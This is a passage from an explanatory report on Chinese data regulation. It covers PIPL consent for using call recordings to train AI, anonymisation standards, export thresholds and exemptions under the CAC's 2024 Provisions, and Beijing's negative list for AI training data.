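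The contract does not mention training, so the draft opinions allow it, provided the buyer breaks no law and infringes nobody's rights. The callers, however, never signed the contract. Article 23 of the PIPL requires a company that passes personal information to another company to tell people who will receive it and why, and to get their separate consent. A general notice about recording does not meet that requirement.

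The courts have applied the rule even between related companies. In a case the Beijing Internet Court released in November 2025, two affiliated apps synchronised users' nicknames, photos and social connections without separate consent. The court held them jointly liable for damages, according to Dai. The chatbot's developer is in a somewhat better position because it did not know about the missing consent.

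Under Article 69 of the PIPL, a company whose handling of personal information causes harm must pay damages unless it can prove that it was not at fault. The certificate is decent evidence that the buyer took care, particularly if the retailer gave false documents to the registration agency. China's Administrative Penalty Law likewise rules out a penalty for anyone who can prove they had no subjective fault, unless another law or regulation provides otherwise. The buyer could therefore make a fair case against a fine under existing law, and point 9 would strengthen it.

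The certificate protects only what the buyer did in good faith. Once the buyer knows that consent is missing, it can't claim to be without fault if it keeps using the recordings. It also can't use the certificate as proof of consent, because a registration agency cannot consent on a caller's behalf. If the retailer lied, the draft registration guidelines make the retailer liable for the harm, and the buyer would presumably have a contract claim too. An agency that registered the data through gross negligence could lose its place on the NDA's list.

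The law on the recordings is fairly clear. Article 47 of the PIPL requires a company to delete personal information it has handled unlawfully. If deletion is technically difficult, the company must stop all processing except storage and protection. The buyer should therefore remove the audio from its training pipeline, along with any transcripts and labelled copies that still identify callers. The buyer could in theory ask the 200,000 people for consent afterwards, but it would first need a lawful way to contact them.

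The model is harder to deal with because the PIPL does not specify whether deleting training data also means deleting what a model has learned from it. If users can get the chatbot to repeat a caller's address, the CAC has a strong argument that the model still contains personal information. On a strict reading of Article 47, the company might then have to stop running the model until it had removed the information. If repeated tests recover nothing about any caller, the argument for withdrawing the model is weaker, though the developer would still have trained it without the legal basis that Article 7 of the Interim Measures requires.

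Point 9 would let the developer keep its rights in the model, which would help if a former employee copied the model or the retailer tried to claim it. But those rights would not authorize the developer to offer the model to the public. The CAC could still order the developer to correct the breach, and the developer might have to retrain from a version not trained on the recordings. This might be only a nuisance for a small fine-tuning job, but it could cost more than the fine if the recordings went into the original training run.

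Once final, the opinions almost certainly could not by themselves oblige the CAC to be lenient, because a policy opinion ranks below a statute and the NDA cannot give the CAC orders. They could still influence a regulator that wants to use its discretion, and cyberspace offices do use theirs. During a 2025 campaign against misuse of AI, Dai notes, Shanghai's office spared five companies a penalty for minor first offences such as skipping a security assessment. A final text signed by the CAC would influence such offices much more, because they would then know how their own superiors want them to treat a certificate.

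### How anonymous is anonymous enough?

The retailer could have avoided most of these problems by properly anonymising the recordings before the sale, since the PIPL doesn't cover anonymised data. Much of the potential market therefore depends on how strictly the authorities define anonymisation. Under Article 73 of the PIPL, data is anonymised only if it doesn't identify a specific person and can't be restored to a form that does. If someone could link the data to a person by using additional information, it is only "de-identified", and the law still protects it.

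This is hard to do with recordings. Removing names and account numbers leaves the caller's voice, and a distinctive complaint about a broken boiler in a small town may be enough to identify someone. Replacing the audio with an edited transcript would help, but the retailer may still have the originals, and if anyone can match a transcript to its recording, the process is arguably reversible. Removing more detail makes the data safer but leaves less for a chatbot to learn from.

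TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee whose tests support the CAC's filing system, has been working on a more practical definition of anonymisation. It opened a consultation on a draft national standard on 27 August 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert. The draft treats anonymisation as a special case of de-identification that is irreversible and leaves an extremely low risk of re-identification, according to Mok's summary (2025, *Secretariat of the National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity of Standardization Administration*). In November TC260 issued draft practice guides on identifying, de-identifying and anonymising personal information.

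"Extremely low" is easier to apply than the statute's "cannot", because an assessor can measure the risk of re-identification but can't prove that it is zero. It still matters a great deal how low the risk must be. If each of the 200,000 callers had a 0.1% chance of being re-identified, about 200 of them probably would be. A regulator that answers for leaks might find that unacceptable, while an agency that wants hospitals and banks to sell data might consider it a good result.

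The NDA has its own national data standards committee, TC609, which has invited organisations to test standards and technical documents in six areas, including anonymisation, according to 上海市经济和信息化委员会's *数据政策Digital Policy*. Liu Liehong, the head of the NDA, chairs the committee (SESEC's *SAC/TC609 (Data) Announced Key Tasks for 2026*). The two committees have some contact, since the CAC was among the government bodies at a TC609 meeting in November 2025 (SESEC's *SAC/TC609 Data 2nd Standards Week in 2025*). But if TC609 ends up with a looser anonymisation test than TC260, a seller could follow the NDA's standard and still face a CAC investigation.

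The two agencies can start from a plan on security in data circulation, which the NDRC and the NDA issued in January 2025 with the CAC's Party office, the industry and public security ministries and the market regulator. The plan calls for anonymisation standards that cover methods, technical measures and the environment in which the data circulates. Controls on that environment may offer a compromise. A developer could train on the retailer's transcripts inside a controlled system, without access to the originals or the ability to take a copy away. Re-identification would then be much less likely than after an open sale. However, the PIPL's definition of anonymisation does not mention such controls, so the CAC would still have to accept that data can count as anonymous in one setting and not in another.

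## Who decides whether data may leave China

Properly anonymised data may leave China freely unless it counts as important data. Important data and most large exports of personal information must go through one of three procedures, and the CAC sets the rules for all of them. The NDA has a formal role only when a free trade zone draws up its own list of data that must still go through one of these procedures.

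### The three procedures

Important data can leave China only through a security assessment. The company first studies the risks itself, then applies to the CAC through the provincial cyberspace office. The assessment's questions include why the data is leaving, how much there is, how sensitive it is and whether the foreign recipient can protect it.

For smaller exports of personal information, a company can choose between a standard contract and certification. If it chooses the contract, the company and the foreign recipient sign terms that the CAC drafted, and the company files the contract with the provincial cyberspace office. If it chooses certification, a professional body examines how the company handles its exports. The CAC and the market regulator issued detailed certification rules that took effect on 1 January 2026.

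Until 2024 these procedures covered far more transfers. Under Article 4 of the CAC's *数据出境安全评估办法* (2022), a company that held personal information on 1 million people needed an assessment to export even one person's record. So did a company that had exported personal information on 100,000 people, or sensitive personal information on 10,000, since the start of the previous year. Other companies needed a contract or a certificate to export personal information, so a foreign firm with 30 staff in China had to complete paperwork with the regulator before its head office could see the payroll.

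In September 2023, the CAC proposed relaxing the rules. Lawyers at Han Kun linked the draft to practical problems with assessments and contract filings, and to pressure on China's economy.

### What the 2024 Provisions changed

The final rules, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Provisions on Promoting and Regulating Cross-border Data Flows* (2024), took effect on 22 March 2024. They exempt several kinds of transfer from all three procedures:

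- personal information that a company really needs to send abroad for a contract with the individual, such as a hotel booking, a remittance or a visa application
- employees' information that it really needs to send for cross-border staff management, under lawful employment rules and collective contracts
- information needed in an emergency to protect someone's life, health or property
- personal information collected abroad and only processed in China, if the company adds no domestic personal information or important data

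Outside these cases, the procedure depends on how many people's information the company has exported since 1 January. Assume that the company doesn't run critical infrastructure and that none of the data is important:

| Exported since 1 January | Procedure |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary personal information on 80,000 people | None |
| Ordinary personal information on 600,000 people | Standard contract or certification |
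| Ordinary personal information on 1.2 million people | Security assessment |
| Sensitive personal information on 5,000 people | Standard contract or certification |

The thresholds for ordinary personal information are 100,000 and 1 million people. Sensitive information has one threshold, 10,000 people, and no exemption for small quantities. A clinic that sends one patient's file abroad therefore needs a contract or a certificate, unless another exemption applies. An operator of critical infrastructure, such as a power grid, needs an assessment to export any personal information not covered by an exemption.

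An assessment is now valid for three years, up from two, as Inside Privacy's *China Eases Restrictions on Cross-Border Data Flows* explains. A company can apply to extend it for another three if the purpose, scope and recipient stay the same and the company has had no major security incident. The expected volume also must not grow by more than 20%, according to Hunton's *China Publishes Official Q&A on Administrative Policies for Cross-Border Data Transfers* (2026). A company approved to transfer the data of 3 million people could plan for 3.6 million in the next period and would need a new assessment to exceed that.

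The exemptions are narrower than they look because the CAC interprets "really needs" strictly. In the July 2026 answers that Hunton summarises, the CAC does not let companies use the staff exemption for job applicants. If the foreign head office takes no part in a hiring decision, the company may not send it the applicants' CVs at all. An exempt company must still tell people about the transfer and assess its effect on their privacy, and it needs their separate consent if consent is its legal basis.

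The thresholds for an assessment had not changed by July 2026, when Shanghai's cyberspace office announced a fine of 10 million yuan for the local branch of Ctrip, a travel company, for exporting personal information without meeting the assessment requirements. This was the largest fine so far under the export rules, according to China Briefing's *Lessons From the RMB 10 Million Ctrip PIPL Fine* (2026). Because the exemption for contracts covers flight and hotel bookings, China Briefing infers that Ctrip was sending more data than its bookings required. The office gave no details, so other travel companies can't tell which transfers broke the rules.

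### What counts as important data?

Foreign companies' most persistent complaint is that they cannot tell which of their data counts as important. Mistakes matter because important data always needs an assessment, and the exemptions for contracts and staff do not cover it.

Article 2 of the 2024 Provisions is the CAC's main reply. It requires companies to identify and declare important data under the relevant rules. But a company need not declare data as important for an assessment unless a department or region has told the company that the data is important or published a description that covers it. This moves most of the risk of vague definitions from companies to the government. Companies have less certainty on long projects, because a ministry can publish a new catalogue after a company has built its systems around the export.

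The car industry already had rules defining important data, but they classed some data as important by its nature alone, without numerical limits or regard to how companies used it. *行稳致远* (Duan, Wang and colleagues of Han Kun, 2026) explains that companies therefore struggled to export low-risk data even when they had a good business reason. In January 2026 the CAC, the NDA and six other bodies issued guidelines with more detailed criteria and exemptions, so the NDA shared in writing rules on which data may leave China.

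Shanghai's new rules give guidance on important data in 13 sectors, according to China Briefing's *Shanghai Data Export Negative List* (2026). Under the rules, personal information may also become important data if it covers more than 10 million people. The threshold falls to 1 million for sensitive information and 100,000 for the most sensitive kinds, such as medical records and bank accounts.

These numbers help, but they also show a problem with the exemptions. A hotel group that sends booking details on 11 million guests abroad would normally rely on the exemption for contracts. If Shanghai treats the whole dataset as important data, the exemption no longer applies and the group needs a security assessment. Liu Jinrui (2024), a legal scholar, asks in *数据跨境双轨制下个人信息出境监管豁免制度的适用与完善* whether personal information that qualifies for an exemption always escapes a security assessment. Liu wants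 a clearer boundary between personal information and important data. More broadly, Zhang, Liu and Liu (2025) find in *行业性数据跨境流动治理* that China's rules distinguish poorly between levels of risk in different industries, tend to treat too much as a security matter, and suffer from weak coordination between departments.

The CAC also replies that important data may leave China once it passes an assessment, as it explains in Geopolitechs' *China Further Clarify Its Outbound Data flow Policy*. By March 2025 the CAC had completed 44 assessments involving important data and rejected 7 of them. The applications covered 509 items of important data, of which the CAC allowed 325 to leave. More than a third of the items therefore stayed in China, although only 16% of the applications failed. Neither figure includes companies that never applied because they expected a refusal.

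### What the NDA gains from a negative list

Under Article 6 of the 2024 Provisions, a free trade zone may draw up a negative list of data that still needs one of the three procedures before export. Companies in the zone may export other data without one. The provincial cyberspace commission, a Party body, approves the list. Some English versions name the provincial cyberspace administration instead, but the Chinese text names the commission. The zone then files the approved list with the CAC and the NDA. The September 2023 draft, which the CAC published a month before the NDA opened, required filing with the CAC alone.

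Filing gives the NDA information and probably some influence, but Article 6 does not provide for either agency to reject a list that the commission has approved. For generative AI services, filing has become approval in practice because the cyberspace authorities can act against a provider that launches without it. The NDA has no comparable power over a free trade zone.

A veto would also be of little use to the NDA, which wants more data to move. If it could block a zone's list, companies there would fall back on the national thresholds, which are usually stricter. To let more data move, the NDA would need the power to remove entries from a list, and Article 6 does not give it that power.

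Local data bureaus have more influence because they help write and run the lists. In April 2026, Shanghai's cyberspace and data administrations jointly issued the city's updated list. Under Beijing's 2024 trial measures, the city's cyberspace, commerce and data bureaus jointly organise the drafting and approval of lists. The cyberspace side still leads. Beijing's explanation of a 2025 plan to ease data exports describes the three bureaus as working under the CAC's guidance and does not mention guidance from the NDA.

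The Network Data Regulations, which rank above the CAC's own rules, confirm this order. Article 34 has the CAC coordinate a special mechanism for data export security, through which departments study national policy and handle major cases. The NDA may well take part, but the article doesn't name it. Article 35 lists the lawful routes for exporting personal information, including the three procedures and the main exemptions, and adds an exemption for transfers needed to meet a legal duty. It also lets the CAC create more routes. Article 36 allows treaties to set their own conditions.

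Article 37 repeats the rule on data that no authority has identified as important, which gives companies firmer protection than the CAC's Provisions alone. Under Article 38, a company that has passed an assessment must keep its exports within the purpose, method, scope, type and scale approved in the assessment.

The CAC also leads some of the diplomacy. In August 2024 it opened talks with the European Commission on exports of non-personal data, after European companies complained that the scope of "important data" was unclear. Internationally, the NDA works more on projects, such as the mechanism for moving datasets across borders that it promised in its June 2026 plan. Any dataset moved through that mechanism would still have to meet the export rules.

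### Sending a training set abroad

Beijing's list has a section on AI training data. The current edition, the Beijing Municipal Government's *中国（北京）自由贸易试验区、国家服务业扩大开放综合示范区数据出境管理清单（负面清单）（2025 版）*, came out in May 2026. It applies citywide and covers nine fields and 67 business scenarios, according to Xinhua's *我国首个银行业数据出境负面清单备案落地北京* (2026). Many of its thresholds are much higher than the national ones. For example, a retailer can export ordinary information on up to 10 million loyalty-scheme members before it needs an assessment, ten times the national limit. In August 2026 the Beijing branch of South Korea's NongHyup Bank became the first bank to use the list, which freed it from filing standard contracts. Xinhua also reports a first case in AI, without details.

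The AI section applies to text, speech and images that AI companies export for model training, algorithm development or product testing. It sets these thresholds for sensitive personal information:

| People whose sensitive information is in the training set | National rule | Beijing list |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5,000 | Standard contract or certification | No procedure, read literally |
| 30,000 | Security assessment | Standard contract or certification |
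| 60,000, as text | Security assessment | Standard contract or certification |
| 60,000, as audio or images | Security assessment | Security assessment |

Suppose the callers in the earlier example of 200,000 customer-service recordings had properly consented to both training and export, and 60,000 of them had mentioned an illness or a bank balance. A Beijing developer would need an assessment to send the audio to a laboratory abroad, but could send written transcripts under a standard contract. The difference makes sense because voices are hard to anonymise. But the list's section on the car industry counts audio itself as sensitive information. If officials took the same view of telephone calls, all 200,000 callers would count, and the developer would need an assessment for the audio however few of them had discussed their health or money.

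The list's catch-all entries for ordinary personal information cover only scenarios other than training, development and testing. Read literally, the list would let a developer export ordinary information on 2 million people for training without any procedure, even though the national rules require an assessment above 1 million. This may be a drafting error, because the equivalent entries in the newer section on self-driving cars apply to "all scenarios". A careful developer would ask the cyberspace office before relying on the gap.

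If the training set contains important data, the number of people it covers does not matter. The list includes high-value sensitive data from AI research that affects the industry's competitiveness, such as algorithm source code, foundation model data and test data. It doesn't define "high-value", so developers face much the same uncertainty that car makers complained about. The AI section doesn't cover video, which presumably remains under the national thresholds.

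The list also ties exports to the CAC's rules on training. Developers must process audio, images and text that contain personal information in line with the basic safety requirements for generative AI services, the standard with the 5% limit on illegal and unhealthy content. A developer may therefore have to filter a dataset for political content before sending it to a laboratory abroad, even if no one in China will use the laboratory's model.

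Companies must file before using the list. Under Beijing's 2026 filing guide, district officials check the documents within ten working days and give a first opinion on whether the list applies. The city's cyberspace office then reviews the case with the commerce and data bureaus. In that review, the data bureau can argue for a generous reading of the list's AI section. The NDA's draft AI data opinions, which forbid unlawful transfers abroad, would not change the thresholds.
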